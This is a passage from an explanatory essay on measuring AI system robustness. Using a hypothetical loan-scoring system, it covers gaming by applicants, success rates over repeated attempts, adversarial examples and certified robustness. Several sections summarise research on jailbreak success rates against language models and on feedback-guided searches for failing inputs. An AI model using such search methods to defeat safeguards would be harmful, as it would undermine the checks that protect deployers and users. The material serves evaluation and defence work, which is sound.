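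For some simple kinds of cost, the Jury can come close to the best possible score by anticipating the changes. If every family can afford 50 extra books and the school wants families that really have 100, it can set the cut-off at 150. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable. The higher cut-off also means that a family with 100 well-read books must buy another 50 or lose the place. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls such costs to deserving people the social burden, and uses lending as an example.

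Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The method did better than a standard classifier even when spammers could make only small changes and its assumptions about how hard those changes were to make were partly wrong. But the changes were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how much real spammers would alter their reviews.

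In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app modelled on those of lenders that score people by their phone use. They offered participants money if the app classed them as, for instance, high earners, and told some participants more than others about how the rule worked. Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to change. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls.

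The experiment measured actual behaviour, but its percentages don't translate into wrong loan approvals, and participants were openly invited to game the app, which a bank is unlikely to do. Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from public programmes. In Colombia, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the rule for benefit eligibility.

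Lenders often respond by keeping their models secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions themselves. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that when a classifier is secret, users try to learn it and then game it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people keep adjusting their features when they can't see the model. Secrecy probably helps somewhat, since disclosure made such a difference in Kenya, but the lender still doesn't face a fixed population.

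*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the perfectly calculating Contestant with applicants who behave more realistically. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models applicants who copy one another, which matters for a lender whose applicants share advice on a forum.

### Testing on yesterday's applicants

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalise the problem to any prediction that influences what it predicts. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once someone uses that model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on its own D(θ). If each error counts as 1 and each correct output as 0, this is the error rate among the people who turn up after deployment. Strategic classification is a special case where D(θ) changes because people alter their inputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey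 of the field, counts adversarial attacks as another.

Perdomo and colleagues also define the average loss of one model on data that results from using another. The hypothetical provider measured this, because its 10,000 applicants were responding to whatever system or loan officer handled applications at the time. No one yet had a reason to change a job title because of the new system. The bank needs the new system's error rate on people who apply once it is in use.

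Providers often deal with such changes by retraining the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function has certain mathematical properties and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Until it does, a provider that retrains every quarter and tests on the previous quarter's applications is testing each model on applications shaped by an earlier model. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining sometimes performed poorly and converged slowly or not at all.

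The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. This is doubtful when users can search for failing inputs, since applicants in the second year can use what others discovered in the first.

Measuring accuracy again after deployment solves much of the problem, but a model's predictions can change the outcomes used to measure it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, where a model finds existing patterns, from steering, where its predictions influence people. Steering can improve a lender's measured accuracy even though its borrowers are worse off and it has learnt nothing new about them.

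*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. That seems too broad to be much use to a deployer, who needs to know how much a particular system's predictions change the outcomes they predict.

### When an average is the right figure

A provider can measure average-case accuracy with a sample and a short formula, and can state the uncertainty. Buyers can compare products if the providers used the same metric and the same test cases. Above all, buyers can use an average to predict totals. A bank that expects 50,000 applications deserving refusal next year can plan for about 1,000 wrong approvals, or roughly 850 to 1,150 after allowing for chance in both the provider's test and the year itself. The bank can then set money aside for these errors, which it couldn't do if it knew only that some input defeats the system.

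All of this holds only if the bank's applicants, once they face this system, resemble those in the reference distribution. That is more likely if they gain little from an error or can't easily search for one.

When the condition fails, comparisons between products become unreliable, as do totals. The manipulation-aware model of Björkegren and colleagues gives up some accuracy on the original data to do better once people respond to it. A provider that hardened its scoring system this way might have to declare an error rate of 2.5% where a competitor declares 2%, and a bank that compared only these figures would buy the system that is easier to game.

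Wrong approvals can rise sharply even if few people adapt their applications to the system. Suppose that one in fourteen of the applicants who deserve refusal does so, and that 30% of these get a loan. That share would grow with repeated attempts. The other thirteen in fourteen behave like the people in the test, with an error rate of 2%. The overall rate is then 13/14 × 2% + 1/14 × 30% = 4%, or 2,000 wrong approvals instead of 1,000, and more than half of them go to applicants who adapted. The provider's test included nobody from this group, so the bank can't use the declared 2% to estimate the group's size or success rate.

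## How repeated attempts change the meaning of an error rate

The hypothetical provider gave each of its 10,000 test applications one attempt. The simplest way to model repeated attempts is to assume that they are independent and that each has the same chance p of success, where success means getting a loan that the bank should have refused. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

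At p = 2%, an applicant has a 9.6% chance of success within five attempts, 51% within 35, 87% within 100 and 99% within 228. The system's error rate per attempt stays at 2% throughout. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same formula to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. According to the paper, the formula may not fit requests of differing difficulty or attackers who adapt.

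### The same error rate with different curves

A credit-scoring system normally gives the same output for the same input, so an applicant who resubmits an identical form gains nothing. Each new attempt has to change something, and that change may not affect the output. The 2% error rate is also an average over everyone in the test, and individual applicants can have very different chances of an error.

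At one extreme, 2% of applicants always get through and the rest never do, perhaps because the model overlooks a kind of debt that only those 2% have. The success rate then stays at 2% however many attempts the bank allows. At the other extreme, every attempt by every applicant has an independent 2% chance of success, so the share of applicants who eventually get through approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The provider's test would show about 200 wrong approvals in either case.

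If applicant i has a chance pᵢ of succeeding on each attempt, the share of applicants who succeed within n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all applicants. In a case in between, 39% of applicants have a chance below 1% per attempt, about 0.6% have a chance above 10%, and the average is 2%. These figures come from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact success rate for any Beta distribution, which simplifies to n/(n + 49) with these parameters.

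| Attempts allowed | The same 2% always succeed | Chances vary between applicants | Every attempt is a fresh 2% draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| 35 | 2% | 42% | 51% |
| 100 | 2% | 67% | 87% |
| 228 | 2% | 82% | 99% |

If each applicant's chance stays the same from one attempt to the next, any mixture of chances that averages 2% gives a result between those in the outer columns. Unequal chances lower the result because extra attempts are wasted on people who would have succeeded anyway. With 35 attempts, one applicant at 4% and another at 0% succeed 38% of the time on average, compared with 51% for two applicants at 2%. A bank that allows 35 attempts can therefore conclude from a declared 2% only that the success rate is between 2% and 51%, and even that range assumes nobody learns from a refusal.

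The provider could narrow this range with fairly little extra work by also running a realistically revised version of each test application. If the same people always pass, all 200 applications that the system approved the first time would pass again. If each attempt is independent, only about four would pass both times. In the middle case, about eight would.

Language models, whose responses usually involve some randomness, show how far apart these curves can be in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When each model gave one response per request, generated without randomness, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to every request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully at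 least once to 74% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 64%. The comparison is not exact, because the single response wasn't a random draw. But if every request had a 1.6% chance of getting a harmful response on each draw, practically all of them would have gotten one long before the 10,000th.

*Bank-World* (2026) reports a similar mixture for AI agents that carry out banking tasks. Each model attempted 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, the model listed as Sol completed eight tasks every time, five tasks never and the other twelve on only some attempts. The model listed as Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once, but none of them all eight times. This benchmark counts successes the operator wants, but the arithmetic is the same for failures.

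After many attempts, the shape of a success curve depends on the cases with very small chances of success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that all n attempts fail shrinks exponentially with n. The average of this chance across problems or prompts often shrinks much more slowly, because a few are so unlikely to succeed on any one attempt that thousands of attempts can fail. In the middle column of the table, reaching a 99% success rate takes 4,851 attempts instead of 228. Applicants with tiny chances add almost nothing to a one-attempt average, so the declared 2% gives very little indication of how many there are.

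Comparing systems on a single attempt can therefore lead a buyer to pick the wrong product. A system that always approves the same 3% of bad applications looks worse than one with a 2% chance of approving a bad application on each fresh attempt. But if every applicant tries twice, the first system is better, because the second now approves nearly 4%. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly altered letters and capitals did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example with 392 attempts at each prompt. With that many attempts, a 1% chance per attempt produces a 98% success rate, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

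### When attempts are limited or cost money

If the bank caps attempts at five instead of 35, and applicants don't learn from earlier attempts, the success rate lies between 2% and 9.6%. A cap can lower the success rate more than a better model can. If the provider halved the error rate to 1% but the bank still allowed 35 attempts, the success rate could be as high as 30%. But a cap works only if the bank recognises returning applicants and applicants don't share what worked.

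If each attempt carries a fee c, an applicant who gains G from a wrongly approved loan has a reason to keep trying while p × G is greater than c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For someone who has no intention of repaying €15,000, an attempt with a 2% chance is worth €300, and one with a 0.03% chance is worth €4.50. A €10 fee would deter this person at 0.03% but not at 2%. It wouldn't deter a broker who can use a successful wording on a hundred such applications, because even at 0.03% an attempt is then worth €450.

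Refusals may also discourage people, with good reason. In the middle case of the table, each refusal makes it more likely that an applicant is one of those with a tiny chance of success. After k refusals, the average chance on the next attempt is 1/(50 + k), which falls to 1% after 50 refusals. If every attempt were a fresh draw, the chance would still be 2%.

### What a test without failures can rule out

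Suppose the provider improves its system and finds no wrong approvals among 10,000 new test cases. The true error rate may still be above zero. A system with error rate p makes no errors in 10,000 cases with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. With any higher rate, the chance of at least one error would be more than 95%, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after N tests without an error is roughly 3/N.

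The same equation gives an attacker's chance of success. If the error rate is 0.03%, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 10,000 cases without a failure therefore can't rule out that such an attacker would almost always succeed. The true rate might be far below 0.03%, or zero, but the test can't show this. To be 95% confident that the attacker would succeed no more than 1% of the time, the provider would need about three million test cases without a failure.

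The 0.03% limit is much more reassuring for a bank that allows each person only five attempts, because it keeps an average applicant's chance of success at or below 0.15%. But if a thousand such applicants share their results on a forum, the chance that at least one of their 5,000 attempts succeeds is 78%.

### Why feedback beats random attempts

The formula doesn't account for the fact that people who search for failures usually learn from each result. If a form has 20 fields and an applicant can truthfully answer each in two ways, there are 1,048,576 possible versions. If only one reaches the approval threshold, someone trying versions at random needs about half a million attempts on average.

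If the bank shows the score and each field contributes to it separately, the same applicant needs at most 21 attempts. They submit the form once, then change one field at a time and keep each change that raises the score. The number of attempts depends on the number of fields rather than on how rare the passing version is. Real models combine fields in more complicated ways, so a search may take longer or get stuck, but the score still makes it much more directed than random guessing.

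A yes-or-no answer alone can also guide a search. An applicant who knows that a stated monthly income of €2,400 fails and €10,400 passes can try the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. If stating a higher income never turns a pass into a fail, seven more attempts are enough to find the lowest passing figure to within €100.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes methods that use earlier results, such as adaptive jailbreaks, from its repeated-attempt calculations. Once people learn from earlier attempts, the figures in the right-hand column of the table are no longer upper limits.

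In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues show how large the gap between random and guided attempts can be. They trained a neural network to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, so by the rule of three, its error rate was probably below 1.5 in 10 million.

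The researchers next started from random points and moved each one, step by step, in the direction that most increased the network's loss, returning it to its sphere after every step. This search found errors that, on the inner sphere, were on average only 0.18 away from their starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Every error lay on one of the two spheres, so it belonged to the same population as the test points. The test sample was representative, but the errors were too rare for 20 million random draws to hit one.

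With a simpler type of network, trained on a million examples, Gilmer and colleagues could estimate the error rate from the network's parameters. The rate was about 10⁻²⁰, so random attempts would practically never find an error, yet errors existed close to ordinary points. The guided search on the original network relied on access to its internals, which a loan applicant doesn't have, though someone with a copy of the software might. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

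### From random noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain why errors can be so close in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ is added to each number in a picture, a classifier will get some share μ of the noisy pictures wrong. When μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a straight-line distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a picture that the classifier gets wrong, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the distance is 2.33σ.

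The result holds for any classifier because it follows from a theorem about shapes, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If 1% of the noisy pictures are errors, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only noise at right angles to that boundary changes a picture's distance from it, and that noise has standard deviation σ. A boundary that cuts off 1% of a normal distribution is 2.33σ from the centre. Half of the noisy pictures are on the boundary's side of the centre, so the median distance is 2.33σ for a half-space and no greater for any other shape.

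This distance is small compared with the noise, which acts in every direction at once and moves a picture with n numbers about σ√n from the original. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise at σ = 0.1 moves it by about 5.54. At the same σ and μ = 1%, half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error. Somebody who can choose the direction therefore needs less than a twentieth of the change that random noise makes to cause an error. Extra accuracy under noise also adds little distance. To double the guaranteed limit of 2.33σ, a developer would have to reduce the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

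The theorem covers pictures that already contain noise. For a clean picture, the same formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error only if the classifier's boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues checked this on several image classifiers by searching for the nearest error they could find, and for most pictures the distance was close to the prediction. In one case, noise that moved a picture of a panda by about 31 made a classifier label it a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. Errors also affected many pictures, not just a few difficult ones. For one model trained on noisy pictures, about 40% of the test pictures had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 under noise.

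The AI Act covers accidental faults under robustness and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity. A provider of an image system might declare a 1% error rate under sensor noise as a robustness level. If the noise is of the kind the theorem describes, this rate also implies that a typical noisy image is close to one the system gets wrong, which an attacker could find. The rate doesn't indicate how many attempts the attacker would need.

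It is less clear how far the result extends beyond artificial noise. Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar bound for their spheres, but found that it doesn't carry over directly to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59, while the errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of 1.3. So real networks could become much more robust without becoming more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

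Many nearby errors may also be useless to the person searching. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that adversarial errors in a controlled image problem fell by 90% when the search could use only realistic images. The remaining errors tended to be hard cases near the true boundary between classes. This restriction doesn't always help, since the errors in the sphere experiment were all realistic, but it probably excludes many errors on a loan form. For example, a 22-year-old tenant who isn't prepared to lie can't use a version of the form that describes a 60-year-old homeowner.

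The geometric argument is also weaker for loan applications. With 20 numerical fields, random noise moves an application about 4.5σ, only about twice the 2.33σ limit. Many real fields are also categorical, so this kind of noise doesn't apply to them. For a credit-scoring system, feedback is a more convincing reason to worry about search than high-dimensional geometry.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

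Failures also accumulate without an attacker. A language model that responds harmfully to one query in a million will do so about once a day if it receives a million queries a day. Since developers can rarely test on that scale, researchers have tried to forecast such failures from much smaller tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted output. The riskiest of 100 queries gives a rough estimate of how risky the top 1% are, and the riskiest of 100,000 would do the same for the top 0.001%. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by score. The highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of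 queries expected in use.

They tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically generated queries for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical method, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they understate the risk. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

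Those figures are for the probability that a model produces one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. A smaller experiment drew at least 100 responses to each query and checked them for useful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time. That is good enough to warn a developer of a problem, but a poor basis for a declared percentage. Jones and colleagues also assume that users' queries come from the same population as the test queries, and that nobody adapts to the model.

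Forecasts of success over many attempts have been more precise. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and automated judge, their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ was off by 12.04 points. The baseline gives no chance of success to a request that failed all 100 attempts, although by the rule of three its success rate could be as high as 3%. Feng and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to all the requests together, which allows for success rates too low to show up in 100 attempts.

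Kazdan and colleagues use the same kind of distribution but make more of their test attempts on the problems where attempts have succeeded least often, since these problems determine the end of the curve. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, some of which produced success rates above 100%. They had 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to check against, so they could not verify forecasts for problems where an attempt's chance of success was below about 1 in 10,000.

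Other researchers estimate small probabilities by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate harmful response rates of around 1 in 10,000. This technique, importance sampling, also did best in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where Wu and Hilton worked with small models and searched for inputs that lead to a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, where plain sampling isn't feasible.

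In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long response, they first find the length that a fixed share of responses exceeds. They then generate more prompts whose responses exceed that length, find a higher threshold among those responses, and repeat until they reach the target length. Three steps with a probability of 10% each would give an overall probability of 0.1%. The estimates varied considerably with the population of prompts, and the researchers say these figures don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An ordinary search for failures finds bad cases but doesn't show how common they are.

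These methods mainly save computation, which a credit-scoring provider rarely needs to do. A score takes a fraction of a second, so the provider could run a hundred variations of each of its 10,000 test applications and count how many applicants are approved at least once. Choosing variations that real applicants would try is harder. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of variations can matter more than the number of runs. The provider also has to decide whether refusal is still correct for each variation, because an extra €500 of monthly income may be a lie or may reflect a pay rise since the first attempt.

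## What worst-case robustness guarantees

To declare worst-case robustness, a provider has to specify a set of inputs and prove that none of them makes the system fail, including those nobody has tried. Running a hundred variations of each test application isn't enough, because the provider still doesn't know what the system will do with the next one.

Worst-case robustness is a much stronger property than good average performance under random disturbance. An image system that gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong has an average-case accuracy of 99% under that noise, but it isn't worst-case robust over the same pictures, because a single failure rules that out. Someone searching for a failure needs only one, and errors under noise usually mean that there is one close to the original picture.

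Researchers usually prove that a system gives the same output for every input near a given one, which doesn't make that output correct. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. A certificate is a distance, or radius, for which a program can guarantee this. If the hypothetical credit-scoring system wrongly approves an application, a certificate guarantees only that the system also approves every application within that radius of it.

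### One input or the whole domain

A local robustness guarantee covers inputs near one reference input, while a global guarantee covers every input the system may receive, such as every combination of permitted values on a loan form. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines both, and its definition of global robustness compares pairs of inputs. Any two inputs in the domain that differ by at most ε must have outputs that differ by at most δ.

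No useful system can be globally robust in its decisions. If it approves some applications and refuses others, two nearly identical applications on opposite sides of the decision boundary will get different answers. Global guarantees therefore either limit changes in the score or exclude inputs near the boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) takes the second approach and covers only inputs on which the network is confident enough. Local methods can handle networks with thousands of neurons, but earlier tools for this kind of global guarantee could handle networks with only tens of neurons.

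When a provider certifies 10,000 test applications, the guarantees are local to those applications and do not cover the bank's next applicant. However, the bank can compute a certificate for each application it receives if the method is fast enough. Suppose the system approves an application and certifies that changing the stated income by up to €300 would not alter the decision. If the applicant overstated their income by €200, they gained nothing, because the system would also have approved the true figure, and the bank does not need to know that figure to rely on the certificate.

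### Following a set of inputs through a model

Formal verification, which the ISO/IEC 24029 standards also cover, calculates the outputs a model can produce for a whole set of inputs at once. An approximate method tracks a range of possible values through each step of the model. Suppose one part of a model adds 2 points for every €100 of monthly income and another part subtracts 1 point. For incomes between €2,000 and €2,400, the first part contributes between 40 and 48 points, and the second between −24 and −20. Adding the extremes gives a range of 16 to 28, but the real range is 20 to 24 because both parts use the same income. If approval takes 26 points, the approximate method can't rule out approval, even though no income in this range would be approved. A method like this can fail to confirm a true guarantee, but if it works correctly, it never confirms a false one.

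An exact method would find the real range but would need much more computation. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero when their input is below a threshold and pass the input on when it is above. With n such units, an exact method may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Exact verification of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

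Verification and attacks together can show how far off an approximate result might be. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested both on 200 pictures from CIFAR-10. One network classified 54% of the pictures correctly. For small changes, the paper's method proved that 50% were both correct and stable, while an attack left 51% correct, so the true share that stayed correct under such changes was between 50% and 51%. On CIFAR-10, the method averaged about 305 seconds per picture, compared with 120 for an established verifier.

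A provider can avoid much of this work by limiting from the start how fast the score can change as the input changes, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose an application scores 575 and approval starts at 600. If the score can't rise by more than 5 points per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 5 units can get the application approved. Brau and colleagues explain that networks with such a limit produce a certificate in a single ordinary run. It is difficult to train these networks to keep most inputs far from the boundary, and without that the certificates are correct but cover only tiny changes.

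### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any existing classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the classifier's most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if this answer has a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. For scale, a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 of the numbers in a picture by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

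The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and in this example 99% of the cloud gets the winning answer. When the input moves, the cloud moves with it and may cover more of the region where the classifier gives other answers. The winning answer's share falls fastest if that whole region lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. With 1% of the cloud beyond it, that boundary is again 2.33σ from the centre, so even in this worst case the input has to move that far before the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

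The true vote share covers infinitely many possible copies, so the provider has to estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, if 9,900 out of 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 98.65%, which reduces the certified radius from 1.16 to 1.11. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, which is 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.91 for 100,000.

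At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, so a bank that issued 10,000 certificates could expect up to ten to be wrong. The ordinary vote at the time of use also relies on a sample, and it may be too close to call. Cohen and colleagues let the system abstain in such cases. On pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. The researchers warn that an attacker could cause many abstentions, which could mean a lot of extra work for a lender that sends unclear cases to staff.

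### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers any change within its radius, whatever the cause, as *RRISE* (2026) notes for smoothing. One certificate could therefore support a provider's statements about both accidental faults and attacks, which the AI Act treats separately. The certificate does not cover larger changes, including some that a person would barely notice. For instance, shifting a picture by one pixel can alter thousands of pixel values, which can make it a large change under the chosen distance measure.

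A certificate also applies to only one trained model. Networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can vary widely in certified robustness, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) indicates. A provider that retrains every quarter would need to certify each new version.

The certifying software can be wrong too. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors that researchers found in the code of one published method. In a demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust, even though attacks found failures within the certified distance. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers, so the network in use differs from the one in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) addresses this difference.

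### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

The usual summary figure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and on which it is ε-robust. Robustness is a worst-case property around each input, but the figure is an average over the test inputs. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because it counts only the correctly classified inputs with a proof of ε-robustness. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because a better attack may find more failures.

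RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on CIFAR-10 pictures and allows an attack to change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. As of April 2026, a model from 2024 still ranked first, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. A normally trained model fell from 94.78% to zero. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 99.5% as the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the leading robust model makes more than twelve times as many errors on them as the most accurate model.

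The best recent certified results come from Lipschitz-based networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy for changes of length up to 36/255. For smoothing, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 62.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, measured on 500 pictures with 99.9% confidence in each certificate.

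| System | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained model | 8/255 per number | 94.78% | 0.0% | Attack |
| RobustBench leader | 8/255 per number | 93.68% | 73.71% | Attack |
| LipNeXt | Length 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | Length 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
| Smoothing | Length 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% | Statistical certificate |

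LipNeXt's 81.7% doesn't show that it is more robust than the leader on RobustBench, because the two models' figures cover different changes to a picture. The leaderboard allows every number in a picture to change by 8/255, which moves the picture by 1.74, about twelve times as far as the 36/255 that LipNeXt's guarantee covers. But that guarantee includes a change of 36/255 to a single number, which the leaderboard doesn't permit. RobustBench lists one model, from 2020, with a proof for the leaderboard's own set of changes. Its proven accuracy was 32.24% and its accuracy under attack was 32.64%, but it classified only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

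Proven accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues proved that a model with 41.0% ordinary accuracy would classify 22.4% of images correctly under any change within a radius of 1. Adding computation may also improve robustness only slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that raising accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 74% to its expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ training operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model.

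Even a certified accuracy of 81.7% leaves 18.3% of test pictures without a guarantee. Users who can choose which picture to start from can concentrate on those.

### Is a worst-case declaration the only honest one?

Someone could argue that a provider of a searchable system should declare a worst-case guarantee or no figure at all:

1. Some users gain from the system's errors and will look for them.
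2. If a failing input is within their reach, someone will find it and others can copy it.
3. Neither a low average error rate nor a series of failed attacks shows that no such input exists.
4. A proof does show this, if the set it covers contains everything attackers will try.
5. Providers can write such a set down for their products.

There is good evidence that average scores and failed attacks don't guarantee worst-case robustness. On RobustBench, the MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, until a better attack reduced this to 73.10%. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a larger correction, in which researchers tested more than 50 defended models with those standard attacks and found that most models' reported robustness was more than 10 percentage points too high.

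People will not necessarily find every failing input within reach. A bank that allows five attempts and checks identities may never see a failure that takes a million attempts to find. It would benefit from knowing how often people find a failing input within five attempts, even if that rate isn't zero.

It is also doubtful that the certified set covers what attackers will do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, finds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that, in network intrusion detection, there is no concrete evidence that real intruders have calculated their changes from a model's internals, as many research attacks do. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

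Loan applicants are even less likely to make dozens of tiny adjustments. The applicant who earns €2,400 and states €3,400 makes one large change, well outside a certified radius of €300. The provider could try to certify a radius of €1,000, but then the system would have to treat most applicants on €2,400 and €3,400 alike, and income would hardly affect its decisions. A small enough change to an image leaves the correct answer the same, but the changes a liar makes to a loan form should alter the decision when they are true.

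### Writing the set down

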